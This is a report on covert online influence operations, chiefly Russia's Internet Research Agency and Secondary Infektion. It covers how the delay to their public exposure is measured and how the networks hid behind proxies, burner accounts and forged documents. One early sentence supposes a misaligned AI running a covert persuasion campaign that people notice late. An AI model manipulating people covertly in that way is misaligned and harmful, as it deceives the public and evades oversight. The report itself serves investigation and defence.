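# How long covert influence operations ran before they were publicly exposed

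## What counts as exposure, and how the delay is measured

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or politics in which the people behind it hide who they are. Social media made such efforts cheap, and since the early 2010s governments, political parties and hired firms have run hundreds of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed networks that originated in 81 countries and targeted at least 135, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Of those networks, 53 originated in Russia, 41 in Iran and 14 in China.

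Some covert influence operations were exposed within weeks, while others ran for more than five years before anyone published evidence of them. Among the best documented are three Russian operations (the Internet Research Agency, Secondary Infektion and Doppelganger) and a Chinese one, Spamouflage. Their histories matter to anyone protecting an election. They are also among the few real records that bear on a newer worry about how late people might notice a persuasion campaign run by a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. But the time an operation ran undetected is hard to define, and published figures for the same operation can differ by years.

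### A hidden source, not false content

Investigators such as Facebook's look for deception about who is speaking, rather than for false stories. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters posted it. The current rules in Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy still apply "agnostic of content or ideology".

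Academic researchers draw the line in much the same place. *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) presents a database of state campaigns. It includes a foreign campaign only if a state coordinated it, aimed it at a specific part of another country's politics, and designed the material to look as if it came from that country. Campaigns that use fake personas to spread true information qualify. The database excludes open propaganda, such as a series of hostile stories about NATO's operation in Estonia that Russian state media and pro-Kremlin outlets published in 2016, because the stories were not made to look Estonian.

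An influence operation can be covert even when the material it spreads is genuine. In a network that Meta removed in 2026, a Russian PR firm and ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, concealed their identities while paying to promote real Reuters and Politico articles to Americans. The articles were about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, and the two organisations also ran surveys at the same time asking Americans whether they liked him.

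This report excludes operations that were never concealed, because they have no hidden period to measure. Not everyone considers concealment essential to an influence operation. In *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*, an essay collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), three members of Twitter's staff argued that Venezuela's system of rewarding citizens for flooding Twitter with pro-government messages is an influence operation, although many of those citizens post openly from their own accounts. They have a point about the system's effect on public debate.

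### Who does the looking

Platform security teams hold the best evidence because they can see the email and IP addresses behind an account, its creation date, and what it does in closed groups. Research firms, university labs and journalists mostly work from open sources such as posts, domain registrations, company records and occasionally leaks. For example, The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes how a Canadian research lab used an Israeli influence-for-hire company's digital infrastructure to identify one of its campaigns, in Angola. Governments can also use intercepted communications and informants.

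AI companies have recently begun to expose operations too, because operators now use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. A tip from OpenAI also led Meta to a Russian network built around an invented think tank, the "International Burke Institute".

These investigators rely heavily on each other's work. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) examined 59 published research reports and found that 26 only cited someone else's conclusion about who was responsible, ten added their own evidence to an outside conclusion, and 19 reached their own. Platforms often brief a few trusted research teams before removing a network, so three reports on the same morning may stem from a single discovery. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign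 influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported weakening cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners ahead of the midterm elections. Fewer shared leads could plausibly slow exposure, though that is a guess.

### Where the clock starts

Investigators "very seldom" find an operation at its beginning, according to *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). They find it in progress, then spend considerable time using partial, changing data to work out when it began. They could reasonably choose the day the operators registered a company, opened their first account, published their first political post, or first aimed a post at a particular country.

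A case from October 2026 shows how much the measured delay can depend on the starting date. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the research firm Alethea, describes a new wave of Doppelganger activity aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. The operators registered three look-alike news domains on a single day in May 2025. They created more than 50 fake personas on X on 6 and 7 September 2026, and on 5 October they created most of the roughly 1,000 accounts that amplified those personas. Posting began on 7 October, and Alethea published its findings by the end of the month. Exposure therefore took a few weeks at most if counted from the first post, but 17 months if counted from the domain registrations.

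It is also unclear whether this was a new operation, since Meta had publicly reported Doppelganger in 2022 and both Meta and Alethea treat later waves as part of the same operation. Martin and colleagues instead count each combination of attacker, target and political goal as a separate effort. Their database therefore lists a Russian campaign to polarise American politics and another to discredit conservative critics of Donald Trump as two entries, each with its own start date. Under that rule, when an old network targets a new country, the delay is measured from the start of the new effort.

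### Where the clock stops

The end point is just as open. Four public milestones cover most of what people mean by exposure:

- **First public report:** someone publishes evidence that a hidden operation exists.
- **Network identified:** someone publicly ties specific accounts or sites together as one operation.
- **Operator named:** someone publicly identifies the particular organisation or group of people running it.
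- **Official confirmation:** a government states the attribution in an indictment, sanction or formal report.

The delay to exposure is the time from an operation's first known activity to one of these milestones, and a delay figure means little unless the milestone is stated. An operation can reach several of them with one announcement. Many operations never get past the second. For example, when Meta removed the "Burke Institute" network, it reported links to "actors in Russia", which identifies a country but not an operator.

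All four milestones are also public events. An intelligence agency may have known about an operation for a year and told only its allies, and a platform may have watched a network for months before acting. The delay to public exposure is therefore an upper limit on how long an operation went undetected, and the true figure may be much shorter.

An invented example shows how these choices affect the measured delay. Suppose a marketing company registers in January 2020. In June 2020 its staff open their first fake accounts and post celebrity gossip. They start posting about domestic politics in January 2021, and in October 2022 they begin targeting voters in a neighbouring country. A newspaper there reports on a suspicious cluster of accounts in January 2023. In June 2023 a research firm links 400 accounts and six websites. Journalists name the company in November 2023, and the neighbouring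 government sanctions it in January 2024.

| Clock starts at | First public report | Network identified | Operator named | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company registered | 3 years | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 10 months | 4 years |
| First account | 2 years 7 months | 3 years | 3 years 5 months | 3 years 7 months |
| First political post | 2 years | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 10 months | 3 years |
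| First post at the neighbour | 3 months | 8 months | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 3 months |

The delay ranges from three months to four years across the cells, even though the operation is the same in each. Three months is the right answer for a voter in the neighbouring country who wants to know how long strangers were trying to influence her before anyone warned her, while four years is right for someone asking how long a company like this can exist before a government formally accuses it.

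### Removal, recognition and attribution

A platform can delete an operation's accounts without anyone realising that there was an operation. Most enforcement is routine work against spam and fake engagement. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) describes regular action against deceptive behaviour that falls short of Facebook's threshold for a coordinated operation. In 2026 Meta reported acting against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them as "pre-aged inventory", since an old account looks more trustworthy than a new one. If an influence operation would have used some of those accounts, no one will ever find out which. A takedown therefore becomes a milestone only when somebody publicly explains what the accounts had in common.

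Fake activity can also be recognized without being removed. Pamment and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought more than 50,000 fake engagements, such as likes, for €300 and then reported the activity to the platforms. A month later, 80% of the accounts were still active.

Attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation, is a separate task and usually a harder one. The Twitter staff in Smith and colleagues' collection described political spam as "easy to see, difficult to attribute". Elise Thomas, an open-source investigator writing in the same collection, similarly noted that mapping a large network of bots can show its scale but offer few ways to find out who runs it, and that even the accounts that seem to lead a campaign may not be traceable to a person.

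To identify the operator, investigators combine several kinds of evidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts Pamment and Smith's framework, sorts this evidence into technical traces such as domain ownership and IP addresses, behaviour such as posting patterns, and context, including language, political circumstances and who stands to gain. All of it can be misleading, because operators mask their IP addresses and one state can make a campaign look like another's. Microsoft's analysts therefore grade their conclusions from low to high confidence and warn that these are "not meant to imply proof, or certainty". Readers may date the third milestone, when someone "named" the operator, differently depending on how much confidence they require. In a database of 520 platform takedown results, Pamment and Smith found a clear attribution in about two-thirds,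 some of them softened with phrases like "individuals associated with".

The fourth milestone depends on politics as much as detection. Pamment and Smith list reasons governments may hold back: an accusation can damage relations with the accused state, agencies have more urgent threats to pursue, and publishing evidence can endanger sources. They cite reports that the European Union's diplomatic service softened a 2020 report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. A long wait for official confirmation may therefore result more from diplomacy than from how well the operators hid.

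### Two ways to get the start date wrong

Even after choosing what to count from, an investigator can get the date wrong, and two common errors push in opposite directions.

Bought and hijacked accounts make an operation look older than it is. In 2019 Jacob Wallis and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, analysed 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state. As Wallis recounts in Smith and colleagues' collection, some had previously advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment. Then, in coordination, they switched to Chinese and began posting about the protests in Hong Kong. The team hypothesised that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought them. Dating the operation from the oldest account would include ordinary spam in its history, so the switch in language and topic is a better marker of when it began.

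But that correction can go too far. Meta found a Russian network aimed at Hungary that used dormant Facebook Pages, some set up months ahead and stocked with legitimate news to seem authentic. The operators renamed the Pages simultaneously just before the campaign started. Those months of preparation belong in the operation's history. Outsiders may not be able to tell a Page that its owner deliberately aged from one that somebody recently bought.

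Deleted posts cause the opposite error, making an operation look younger than it is. Alethea estimated that the October 2026 network produced at least 150,000 quote-posts (posts that embed another post) between 7 and 9 October. By 10 October only about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts. Pamment and Smith point out that most outside researchers cannot examine removed content unless they saved it beforehand. An investigator who starts a year later may find that the earliest surviving post dates from well into the campaign. The delay then appears shorter than it was, especially if the platform removed most of the early activity.

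There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Where both are possible, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single date. The range should run from the oldest account that investigators can tie to the operators to the oldest surviving political post.

### Delay is not duration

Operations often continue after exposure. In Meta's experience, disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and Doppelganger was still active in October 2026 despite sanctions and domain seizures. If the invented marketing company above carried on under a new name until January 2027, its operation would have lasted seven years, but the delays in the table would not change.

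The delay to exposure can also be longer than the operation itself. Nimmo describes a Polish operation on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but failed to catch on, and its traffic fell back to zero within a couple of hours. If investigators had needed a month to write it up, the delay would have been hundreds of times longer than the operation.

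## The Internet Research Agency: reported in Russia within weeks, recognised in the United States after years

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid hundreds of people to post political comments online under invented names. Russians nicknamed it the "troll factory". Journalists got inside its offices and wrote about them within seven weeks of its registration. An American news site reported on its English-language work less than two months after that work began. But the accounts it used around the 2016 US presidential election began to be exposed only in September 2017.

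### The first reports, in Russia

The Internet Research Agency was registered as a legal entity in Russia on 26 July 2013. Its exposure began with a job applicant, according to *The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls*, a history of the Russian reporting published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Natalya Lvova answered an advertisement for an "internet operator" and then described the interview on VK, a Russian social network. Each employee had to write around 100 comments a day. A coordinator showed her some of the comments and told her that the day before, they had all written in support of Sergei Sobyanin, who was running for re-election as mayor of Moscow, and that now they were slandering his opponent, Alexei Navalny.

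Two journalists, apparently alerted by her post, also applied for jobs. Alexandra Garmazhapova worked for Novaya Gazeta, an independent newspaper, and Andrei Soshnikov for Moy Rayon, a local paper in St Petersburg. The agency photocopied applicants' passports but did not check who they were. Garmazhapova listed the signs on the office doors, which showed separate departments for bloggers, commentators and social media specialists. The manager who interviewed her said the agency used people because search engines sometimes banned robots. Soshnikov published links to some of the agency's posts, including a LiveJournal blog post that called Navalny "the Hitler of our time".

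Novaya Gazeta's article appeared on 9 September 2013, 45 days after the registration. The actual delay may have been longer. Garmazhapova saw screenshots of comments attacking the Russian edition of *Forbes* in May 2013, which suggests that the work began before the registration. Counted from May, the delay was about four months.

The operation's existence, its operator's name and some of its posts became public almost together, because the reporters had been in the building. Everything they found was in Russian, and nearly all of it concerned Russian politics. In a case study for an Australian defence research programme, Saletta, Stearne and Ebbott call the agency's existence and objectives "an open secret in Russia".

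### The American project, and a leak within two months

The start of the agency's American work is unusually well documented. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the agency, two companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, and 13 people including Prigozhin. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (U.S. Department of Justice), the agency had formed a department aimed at Americans by about April 2014, which staff sometimes called the "translator project". An internal report that leaked in 2014 gives 10 April as the start of the department's trial period.

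The leak came from a hacker collective called Anonymous International, which obtained several hundred emails sent to Igor Osadchy, the project's apparent leader. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* appeared on 2 June 2014, 53 days after the trial began. It named the agency and reported that, on an average day, each commenter had to post 50 times on news articles while running six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. The April budget of more than $75,000 covered 25 employees. Other emails showed one of the agency's accountants approving payments with an accountant at Concord, Prigozhin's catering company. Osadchy denied ever working for the agency and called the documents an "unsuccessful provocation".

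The hackers released more files the next day. According to BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans*, the staff left more than 2,500 comments on 30 news sites, tweeted 1,220 times from 12 accounts and made five YouTube videos during the trial period. The reporter was the 51st person to watch one of the videos. The files listed a few accounts by name, the most popular of which had 3,363 followers.

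Within eight weeks of the start of the operation aimed at the United States, journalists had published evidence of it, named the operator and tied a handful of accounts to it. The journalist Seth Hettena later wrote that few people were paying attention.

Prosecutors found that the agency's staff responded to public reporting between June 2014 and June 2015 by deleting email accounts they had used. From about June 2014 the agency also worked through a series of other companies, such as Internet Research LLC and GlavSet LLC. But it continued to operate, and two days after BuzzFeed's first article, two employees who had lied on their visa applications began a three-week trip through at least nine US states to gather intelligence.

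### Whistleblowers and hoaxes

More evidence emerged in Russia early in 2015, when Soshnikov published material from an insider, including photographs, video, written task sheets and a partial list of accounts. He also traced the company's ownership to Concord. DFRLab dates the article to February, but March is more likely because the article covers how staff reacted to the murder of the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov on 27 February. *We researched Russian trolls and figured out exactly how they neutralise certain news* (Kurowska and Reshetnikov, 2018) also dates the leak to March and puts the list at more than 500 accounts.

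With those documents, outsiders could match individual posts to the agency's orders. Global Voices, an international citizen-media site, did this on 14 March 2015 for a persona called Natalya Drozdova. "Drozdova" had profiles on LiveJournal, Twitter, Facebook, Google+ and VK, and wrote mostly about everyday matters such as a quarrel with a shopping-mall janitor. Soshnikov's documents listed the real employee who ran the accounts. On 28 February the agency had told its writers to present Nemtsov's murder as a provocation meant to bring protesters onto the streets, and the same day "Drozdova" wrote that Nemtsov's own side had sacrificed him for that purpose.

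Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who had worked undercover at the agency for two months, told her story publicly in April 2015. Her department wrote only for LiveJournal. She knew that some colleagues posted in English, but she had not done that work and could not supply a list of American personas. She later sued the agency for employing her without a contract and won one rouble in compensation.

Adrian Chen's article "The Agency" followed in *The New York Times Magazine* on 2 June 2015. Talking Points Memo's *The Foreign Troll Farms Never Went Away* describes Chen as the first journalist to cover the subject for a large mainstream audience. His main American example was a hoax on 11 September 2014. Fake accounts spread reports of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana, backed by fake videos and imitations of news sites such as CNN's, according to Defense One's *What Is the Internet Research Agency?*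 Many of the same Twitter accounts later spread a false report of an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Just under nine months passed before anyone named the operator of the Louisiana hoax.

Chen also described both hoaxes on public radio two days after publication, in APR's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015). By mid-2015, an interested American could have known the agency's name, address and probable owner, and that its staff impersonated Americans. The agency had already been discussing how to interfere in the 2016 election for about a year.

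### Finding the accounts

The US government first spoke publicly about the Internet Research Agency's role in the election on 6 January 2017. The declassified assessment in *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), published by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has two bullet points on the Internet Research Agency. One describes its "likely financier" as a close ally of Putin. The other cites an unnamed journalist who had noticed that some accounts apparently linked to Russian trolls began supporting Donald Trump as early as December 2015. The assessment lists no accounts, and the intelligence agencies withheld their supporting evidence.

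The following month, somebody offered internal files from the agency's US department for sale on a Russian "information exchange", but no one bid, according to Raw Story's *Russia's 'troll farm' helped incite a violent Confederate rally in Georgia* (2018), which summarised an investigation by The Daily Beast.

On 6 September 2017 Facebook announced that it had removed 470 accounts "likely operated out of Russia" and disclosed that Russians had bought political advertising on its platform. Three weeks later Twitter said it had suspended 201 accounts linked to those on Facebook. Neither company published the account names, but on 17 October Polina Rusyayeva and Andrei Zakharov of the Russian outlet RBC published a leaked list of the agency's most effective accounts, sorted by theme, with headings for race, politics, and religion and minorities. Researchers outside the companies could then look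 up the accounts and study their posts.

The indictment of 16 February 2018 gave the fullest account of how the operation worked. Prosecutors had internal emails, budgets and details of the bank accounts through which Concord sent money. They thanked Facebook, Oath, PayPal and Twitter for "exceptional cooperation" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. They also quoted an email that an employee, Irina Kaverzina, sent to a relative a week after Facebook's announcement. She wrote that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)" and that she had been busy covering tracks with her colleagues.

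| Date | Public step | Evidence behind it | Time since 10 April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2014 | BuzzFeed reports the US project and names the agency | Hacked emails, budgets and work plans | 53 days |
| 2 June 2015 | Chen links US hoaxes to the agency | Former employees, overlapping Twitter accounts | 1 year 2 months |
| 6 January 2017 | US intelligence assessment mentions the agency | Classified intelligence, a journalist's observation | 2 years 9 months |
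| 6 September 2017 | Facebook announces the removal of 470 accounts | Advertising purchases | 3 years 5 months |
| 17 October 2017 | RBC names the most effective accounts | Leaked account list | 3 years 6 months |
| 16 February 2018 | US indictment | Internal emails, financial records, company data | 3 years 10 months |

Journalists named the operator almost at once, but nobody publicly identified the main network until eight months after the government's first official statement. The delay ranges from under two months to nearly four years, depending on which milestone counts as exposure.

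The longer figures also depend on treating the American work as one continuous operation. The clumsy accounts of spring 2014 were not the ones that later drew large audiences. The agency had begun buying advertisements to promote its pages by 2015, and it staged its first US rallies in June 2016. The earliest election advertisement that prosecutors listed dates from 6 April 2016, exactly 17 months before Facebook's announcement, which came ten months after the vote.

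### Why knowing about the agency did not expose its accounts

Language explains very little of the American delay, even though Russian journalists did most of the early work and published it in Russian. The articles of September 2013 came out before the American project existed, and from June 2014 onwards anyone could read about that project in English. DFRLab complained that the agency "was exposed so brilliantly in Russia, but ignored so utterly in the United States". This is a little too strong, since BuzzFeed and Chen had published articles about it, but little followed from them.

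A more serious obstacle was that the public evidence did not link the company to its American accounts. Reporters in St Petersburg could stand behind an employee and read the screen, and Soshnikov's documents matched personas to employees, but nobody published an equivalent list for the translator project until RBC did. The people who talked were also unlikely to have such a list. Estimates put the agency's staff at 800 to 900, and only a little over 80 employees worked on the United States even in July 2016, so most potential whistleblowers would have known about as much as Savchuk did.

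It was also hard for outsiders to trace accounts such as the Facebook pages "Heart of Texas" and "Blacktivist" to the company. Staff connected through servers in the United States, so their activity appeared to come from there. They registered hundreds of email addresses with American providers under false names. In 2016 they also used the stolen identities of real Americans, including social security numbers, to open PayPal accounts.

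The posts were also harder to identify than they had been in 2014. The early commenters wrote poor English and followed the Kremlin's script so closely that they gave themselves away whenever they discussed Russia or Ukraine. Later staff were told to avoid mentioning Russia and focus on subjects that divided Americans, such as guns and race. They worked shifts timed to US time zones, kept lists of US holidays, and received feedback on whether their posts looked authentic. Some of this may have been a response to the early exposure, though prosecutors directly link only the deleted email accounts to press reports.

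Even people who dealt with the operators did not realise who they were. From June 2016 the agency's staff posed as American activists and organised rallies that real people attended. They persuaded a Trump campaign volunteer to provide signs, and paid someone in Florida to build a cage on a flatbed truck for a performer dressed as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. Prosecutors describe the campaign workers who dealt with them as "unwitting". Ordinary users who only saw the posts had much less evidence of who was behind them.

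Still, a determined outside search might have found something. Saletta and colleagues describe how the researcher Lawrence Alexander used open data in 2015 to connect the agency to about 20,000 pro-Kremlin Twitter accounts, most of them automated. The Louisiana and Atlanta hoaxes used some of the same accounts. The journalist cited in the US intelligence assessment had noticed apparent troll accounts switching their subject from Ukraine to Trump. Any of these leads could have started a wider search, especially by someone with access to a platform's own records.

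The platforms had the best chance of finding the network. The agency paid for its political advertisements partly through Russian bank accounts and credit cards, often in the names of Americans it had invented, a mismatch that should have stood out to anyone who checked. Twitter's experience also suggests that searching was fairly quick once it began. Three weeks after Facebook's announcement, Twitter reported 201 linked accounts, and it later gave Congress a list of 2,752. Its search was much easier because Facebook had already identified several hundred related accounts. But most of what the platforms needed seems to have been in their records well before September 2017.

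There is little sign that anyone was using those records to look for foreign propaganda in 2014. When BuzzFeed asked five American sites about the Russian comments, WorldNetDaily replied that it could not monitor for them and the others did not respond. These sites were publishers with comment sections, so this is weak evidence about Facebook or Twitter. Facebook's long delay is better evidence. It suggests, at least, that any search the company made before 2017 was ineffective.

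Low expectations probably explain much of the delay in the United States. The first American coverage made the operation look ridiculous, with its incoherent comments, videos that almost nobody watched and an account named @I_am_ass_. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Russian trolls were a nuisance and easy to spot. The leaked documents described an aim to turn Americans against their government on subjects such as gun rights, taxes and religion, but the trial results gave little reason to take it seriously. Anyone who learned about Russian trolls in 2014 would have been looking for bad English and praise of Putin, while the agency was building pages about Texas and police violence that had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016.

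Journalists and researchers could not expose the network, most likely because they could not link the company to the accounts. The platforms did not expose it, most likely because they did not search effectively. Expectations matter mainly because they affect whether anyone searches. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed to the delay of three years and five months, because Facebook could have had a dedicated team in 2015 and still given it other priorities.

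### Later networks in Ghana and around Peace Data

The same operator was behind two later efforts. After the agency was exposed, people formerly associated with it set up successors in St Petersburg and, as Saletta and colleagues note, "as far afield as Ghana". In March 2020 Facebook removed a network that the Russian operators ran through Ghana. That September, after a tip from the FBI, it removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news outlet.

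Neither case has a start date as firm as the translator project's, so a precise comparison with the American accounts is not possible.

If both networks did come to light sooner, the platforms' larger investigative teams and better detection would only partly explain it. Investigators also knew the operator by then and had thousands of its old accounts to compare with new ones, and the FBI had been studying it for years. A new operator might still have gone unexposed for as long as the agency did.

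## Secondary Infektion: more than five years before the first accounts were found

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that spread forged documents through internet forums and blogs. Its earliest known post dates from 12 January 2014. Facebook announced on 6 May 2019, just under five years and four months later, that it had found some of the accounts. Nobody has publicly identified the organisation behind them, whereas reporters had named the Internet Research Agency years before anyone found its main American accounts.

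Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, give the fullest account of the operation. Working at Graphika, a company that analyses social media networks, they found at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms, including more than 250 suspected forgeries. The items run from January 2014 to early 2020, an average of about one a day, and many are copies or translations of the same article.

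### How a forgery spread

The operators typically began a story by forging a document, such as a letter from a minister or a screenshot of a senator's tweet. They opened a new account on a blogging site or forum, posted an article presenting the document as a leak, and abandoned the account. Other new accounts translated the article and copied it to other sites, often citing the first post as their source. Sometimes longer-lived accounts on Facebook or Twitter then promoted the story to politicians, journalists or sympathetic groups.

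One story from June 2018 concerned the former spy Sergei Skripal, whom Britain accused Russia of poisoning earlier that year. On 4 June, a new account on the blogging site Medium used a forged document to claim that Britain was pressing Swedish scientists to support the accusation. The same day, a user called "Peterblom", or a similar name, posted the same text on five other sites, including a British student forum. A Spanish translation appeared on two sites the next day under the name "Tiagorivas", and a Ukrainian one followed on 21 June under a third name.

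Researchers call these throwaway profiles burner accounts, and many lasted less than an hour. One on a German forum about China was last active seven minutes after it was registered. Another, on Reddit, posted its only comment 70 seconds after it was created. Platforms that worked with Graphika found that the operators also used proxy servers and internet-based phone numbers and disguised their language settings.

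The operators were less careful between 2014 and 2016, when they also ran a few recurring personas. Researchers call the oldest the "Blue Man" because his profile picture was a blue-tinted photograph of Alexei Navalny. He wrote at least 226 posts on six Russian-language platforms, first attacking Navalny's circle and then, from late February 2014, mostly Ukraine. "Steven Laack" claimed to be a Swedish immigrant to the United States, and "Josef Hashever" used a picture of Prince Charles. Four of the Twitter accounts from this period were supposedly run from different countries, but all posted mainly on weekdays, at hours that would suit a work shift in Moscow.

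Most of these characters stopped posting in mid-2016, and the operation then relied almost entirely on burner accounts. Nimmo and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the publicity around Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee may have made the operators more cautious, or that the characters' small audience was not worth the risk.

Burner accounts can explain only part of the delay, because they dominated for only a little under three years before Facebook's announcement. For about two and a half years before that, the operators reused names, pictures and Twitter accounts, yet nobody publicly connected them. A better explanation for those early years is probably that far fewer researchers were looking for such campaigns.

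### People caught individual fakes

Many readers noticed that something was wrong with a particular post. In February 2015 a Swedish reader responded to a clumsy article about a Russian aircraft by asking, "What kind of Putin troll wrote this?" In March 2016 the operators published a forged letter from Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, who discovered it and publicly criticised its formatting and English. The government of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia demanded that Politgraben, one of the operators' blogs, delete an article containing a forged letter.

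The delay would be between one and roughly two years if a reader's comment or a minister's correction counted as the first public report. But proving that one letter is fake does not show that the same people are forging others. The Swedish reader guessed correctly about the article, but could not have known from it that "Steven Laack", the supposed immigrant in America, was part of the same operation and was also promoting the article.

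Anti-spam software also removed some of the posts. In September 2017 a burner account posted an article about Catalonia to Reddit's forum for Spain, and an automatic filter removed it because the account was only 21 minutes old. The removal kept the article from readers but gave nobody a reason to look for others like it. Nimmo and colleagues think that such removals have erased a significant part of the operation's history. Their figure of 2,500 items is therefore a minimum, and the operation may have begun before January 2014.

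### Following Facebook's leads

*Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) reported the first discovery, a small network of 16 Facebook accounts, four Pages and one Instagram account. About 1,100 accounts followed the Pages. Facebook found the network through a continuing internal investigation into suspected Russian activity and attributed it to Russia based on technical signals that the announcement does not describe. The same announcement covered an unconnected Russian network more than four times as large, so a casual reader could easily have overlooked the smaller one.

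Facebook gave DFRLab the names of the accounts shortly before removing them. Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019) traced the operation across more than 30 platforms and published their results on 22 June in *Operation Secondary Infektion*. They named it after Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign that accused the United States of creating the AIDS virus.

Facebook's list was useful because it included accounts the operators had used repeatedly. One belonged to the Blue Man and dated from March 2015. Another posed as an Austrian nationalist and often shared articles by newly registered authors. Each of those shares led researchers to a burner account's post, which they might otherwise never have connected to the operation.

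Aleksejeva and colleagues describe one such trail, which led from an account on Facebook's list, through several unknown accounts, to another account on the list. It began with a supposedly Irish page that had shared a Medium article by "Dama Mroczna", who never posted there again. The researchers found the same text, published the same day, on a conspiracy site called Before It's News. It was posted by "Anna Mroczna", who had the same profile picture and had posted nine times. Another of her articles claimed that a Ukrainian website had put Donald Trump on a blacklist. That text had appeared a day earlier on Medium under the name "Mike Davidson", another author with a single post. A Spanish translation had appeared on at least three forums, and a different account on Facebook's list had shared it.

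The operators linked their own posts by copying articles word for word, publishing translations within days and naming earlier posts as sources. After enough examples, even the single-use accounts became useful evidence. One such account means little by itself, because many ordinary people register on a forum, post once and never return. It is much harder to explain innocently when it posts a forged letter in Russian-sounding English on the same day that several others post the same text.

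### The leaked trade papers

On 21 October 2019 the operators used a Reddit account called "gregoratior" to post apparently genuine papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States. They wrote in the introduction that "Great Britain is standing on her knees". Other new accounts upvoted the post and spread the papers in German, while a Twitter account tagged British politicians and journalists. The papers attracted little attention until somebody emailed them to activists and the opposition Labour Party.

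On 27 November, about two weeks before a general election, Labour's leader Jeremy Corbyn presented the papers to the press. He said they showed that the Conservatives were plotting to put the National Health Service up for sale in the talks, according to The Moscow Times' *Leak of Classified Papers Ahead of UK Election Tied to Russian Operation* (2019). The story received wide coverage in Britain and abroad.

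Nimmo (2019) reported in *UK Trade Leaks* on 2 December that the leaked trade papers had spread online in much the same way as Secondary Infektion's forgeries. He thought the similarities were too close to be a coincidence but could not rule out a skilled imitator. On 6 December, Reddit banned 61 accounts and tied the leak to Secondary Infektion itself. Reddit said in a statement that day that it had received reports of suspect accounts, along with indicators from law enforcement, and had used those accounts to find more.

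Nimmo's report came six weeks after the papers first appeared on Reddit, but only five days after Corbyn presented them. The attention clearly helped, as did DFRLab's June report, which gave investigators a known pattern to compare with the leak. Nimmo had worked on that report before moving to Graphika. If the operators had leaked the papers in 2017, the leak might have caused the same uproar without anyone recognising the accounts that first posted them.

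Exposing the accounts did not settle the political argument, because nobody had shown the papers to be false. Nimmo and colleagues argue that platforms should not be expected to remove reports about genuine leaks, given the public interest in them. Russian hackers had taken the papers from the email account of Liam Fox, a former British trade secretary, according to Recorded Future's *Operation Secondary Infektion Continues Targeting Democratic Institutions and Regional Geopolitics* (2021).

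### Reconstructing six years of posts

Reddit left the 61 banned accounts visible so that outsiders could study them. In *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo (2019) found that 38 of the accounts had no link to the trade papers or to any forgery that researchers had already documented. From this material he identified 44 stories going back to October 2016.

The investigation then grew quickly. In Raw Story's *Russian troll factory 'Secondary Infektion' caught spreading disinformation* (2020), Nimmo described an "investigative breakthrough" in January 2020 and said his team had not expected to find so much. Other researchers were also recognising the method, and the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future and the Daily Beast each published new cases in April. Graphika released its full reconstruction on 16 June 2020.

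To decide which items belonged to the operation, Nimmo and colleagues looked for a combination of traits:

- very short-lived accounts, mostly used for one post
- forged documents
- the same combinations of websites and forums
- the same peculiar language errors.

In some cases there was further evidence, because the operators' recurring characters had shared a story that appeared nowhere else. The combinations of websites were also distinctive. In 2018, for example, English versions of a story would appear on Medium, a British student forum and a forum about the Pakistani civil service, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody else was using those three sites together.

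Graphika kept only high-confidence items in its main set. It was less sure that Secondary Infektion was behind a Russian-language story from 2020 claiming that an American-backed laboratory in Kazakhstan had created Covid-19. The accounts behaved in the operation's usual way, but the researchers found no translations of the story, and by then an imitator could have read about the method.

This caution reduces the risk of including somebody else's posts, but it also means the reconstruction mostly covers burner accounts and forgeries, because those are what the researchers searched for. If the same organisation also ran popular pages written by native speakers, with no forged letters, Graphika would probably have missed them.

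| Date | Public step | Evidence behind it | Time since 12 January 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2019 | Facebook announces the first accounts | Technical signals | 5 years 4 months |
| 22 June 2019 | DFRLab connects posts on over 30 platforms | Facebook's list, copied text, reused accounts | 5 years 5 months |
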